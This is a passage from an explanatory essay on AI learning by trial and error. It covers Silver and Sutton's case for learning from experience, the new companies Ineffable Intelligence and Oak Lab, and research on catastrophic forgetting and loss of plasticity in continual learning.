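The need to learn about causes gives a more general reason to expect trial and error. Bareinboim and colleagues' theorem implies that a learner with no access to experiments, its own or other people's, has to rely on assumptions about causes. Correct assumptions are sometimes enough, as when astronomers worked out how the planets move without experimenting on them. But the astronomers relied on a theory of motion that other people had tested by experiment, and on telescopes improved over generations of trial and error. No known general learner has managed without trial and error, though it may not be strictly necessary for intelligence.

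### Starting without human data

David Silver and Richard Sutton accept that trial and error is needed, and want machines to do much more of it themselves. In their 2025 paper *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they argue that an agent limited to human data can't get far beyond what people already know. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence*, they expect experience to become the main source of improvement, and data from experience to eventually far exceed the amount of human data used today.

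"Welcome to the Era of Experience" describes agents that would learn continuously over months or years, instead of in short conversations. Their rewards would come from measurable effects on the world instead of a person's opinion of each answer. For example, a health assistant might learn from a user's heart rate and sleep, and a language tutor from a student's exam results.

An example in "Welcome to the Era of Experience" shows how useful a human starting point can be. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system for proving theorems, began with about 100,000 formal proofs by mathematicians, then generated 100 million more by trial and error. The paper makes a good case that practice can take a system far beyond the human record, but it doesn't show that the system could have done without that record.

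Silver left DeepMind and started Ineffable Intelligence to try something close to that. *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás de nova aposta bilionária*, in Folha de Pernambuco, says the company aims to build agents that learn continually by trial and error in world models, without depending on human data. Silver compares human data to a fossil fuel that provided a wonderful shortcut, and systems that learn for themselves to a renewable fuel. *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026. Junhyuk Oh, who led the search for a new learning rule, now runs the company's work on reinforcement learning.

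A system trained "without human data" can still depend on human knowledge. AlphaZero used no human games, but people gave it the rules. A general agent has no equivalent set of rules, so either someone must write a simulator for it, which again builds in human knowledge, or it must learn a world model from real data. If Ineffable's agents became generally capable, that would show that a learner doesn't need to imitate people, but the agents would still have depended on designers whose own intelligence evolved. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the cause might be a weak algorithm, a poor simulator or too little computation.

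Sutton takes a different approach at Oak Lab, the company he founded with Khurram Javed in July 2026. He calls current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" in The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*. Oak Lab aims to build an agent that keeps learning while it is in use, without storing old data and retraining on it, according to Nichols (2026) in *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*. Its long-term target is a system with a trillion parameters that runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses. Javed says this is impossible with current technology but might be achievable in five to ten years.

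Sutton says that prior knowledge and learning ought to be "friends", and Javed is happy for a model to have as much pretraining as its developers like. They object to freezing the model's weights afterwards. Javed describes people who lose the internal sense of where their limbs are and at first can't walk at all. Over two or three years, some learn to walk again by watching their feet. No prior could have prepared them for exactly this, so their brains had to replace an assumption that had been true all their lives.

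Today's networks are bad at this kind of change. If a developer updates a model on one new example at a time, the updates tend to damage what the model learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Sutton proposes giving each weight its own learning rate, which the system also learns. Most weights would barely change, so a new example would alter only the relevant parts of the network.

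Networks can also gradually lose the ability to learn. In *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024), Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained networks on a long series of tasks, each requiring the network to distinguish two kinds of image. With standard training, accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about as low as a much simpler linear model. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, prevented the decline by regularly replacing a few little-used units with new random ones. The new units act as small trials, and training keeps the useful ones, so variation and selection occur within a single learner's lifetime, without a population.

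That result predates Oak Lab and concerns image classification, a much narrower problem than building a general agent. Neither Oak Lab nor Ineffable seems to have announced results of its own by early October 2026. Javed expects systems built on the new methods to perform worse than existing ones at first, and he gives this as a reason large companies with products to sell are unlikely to try the methods.
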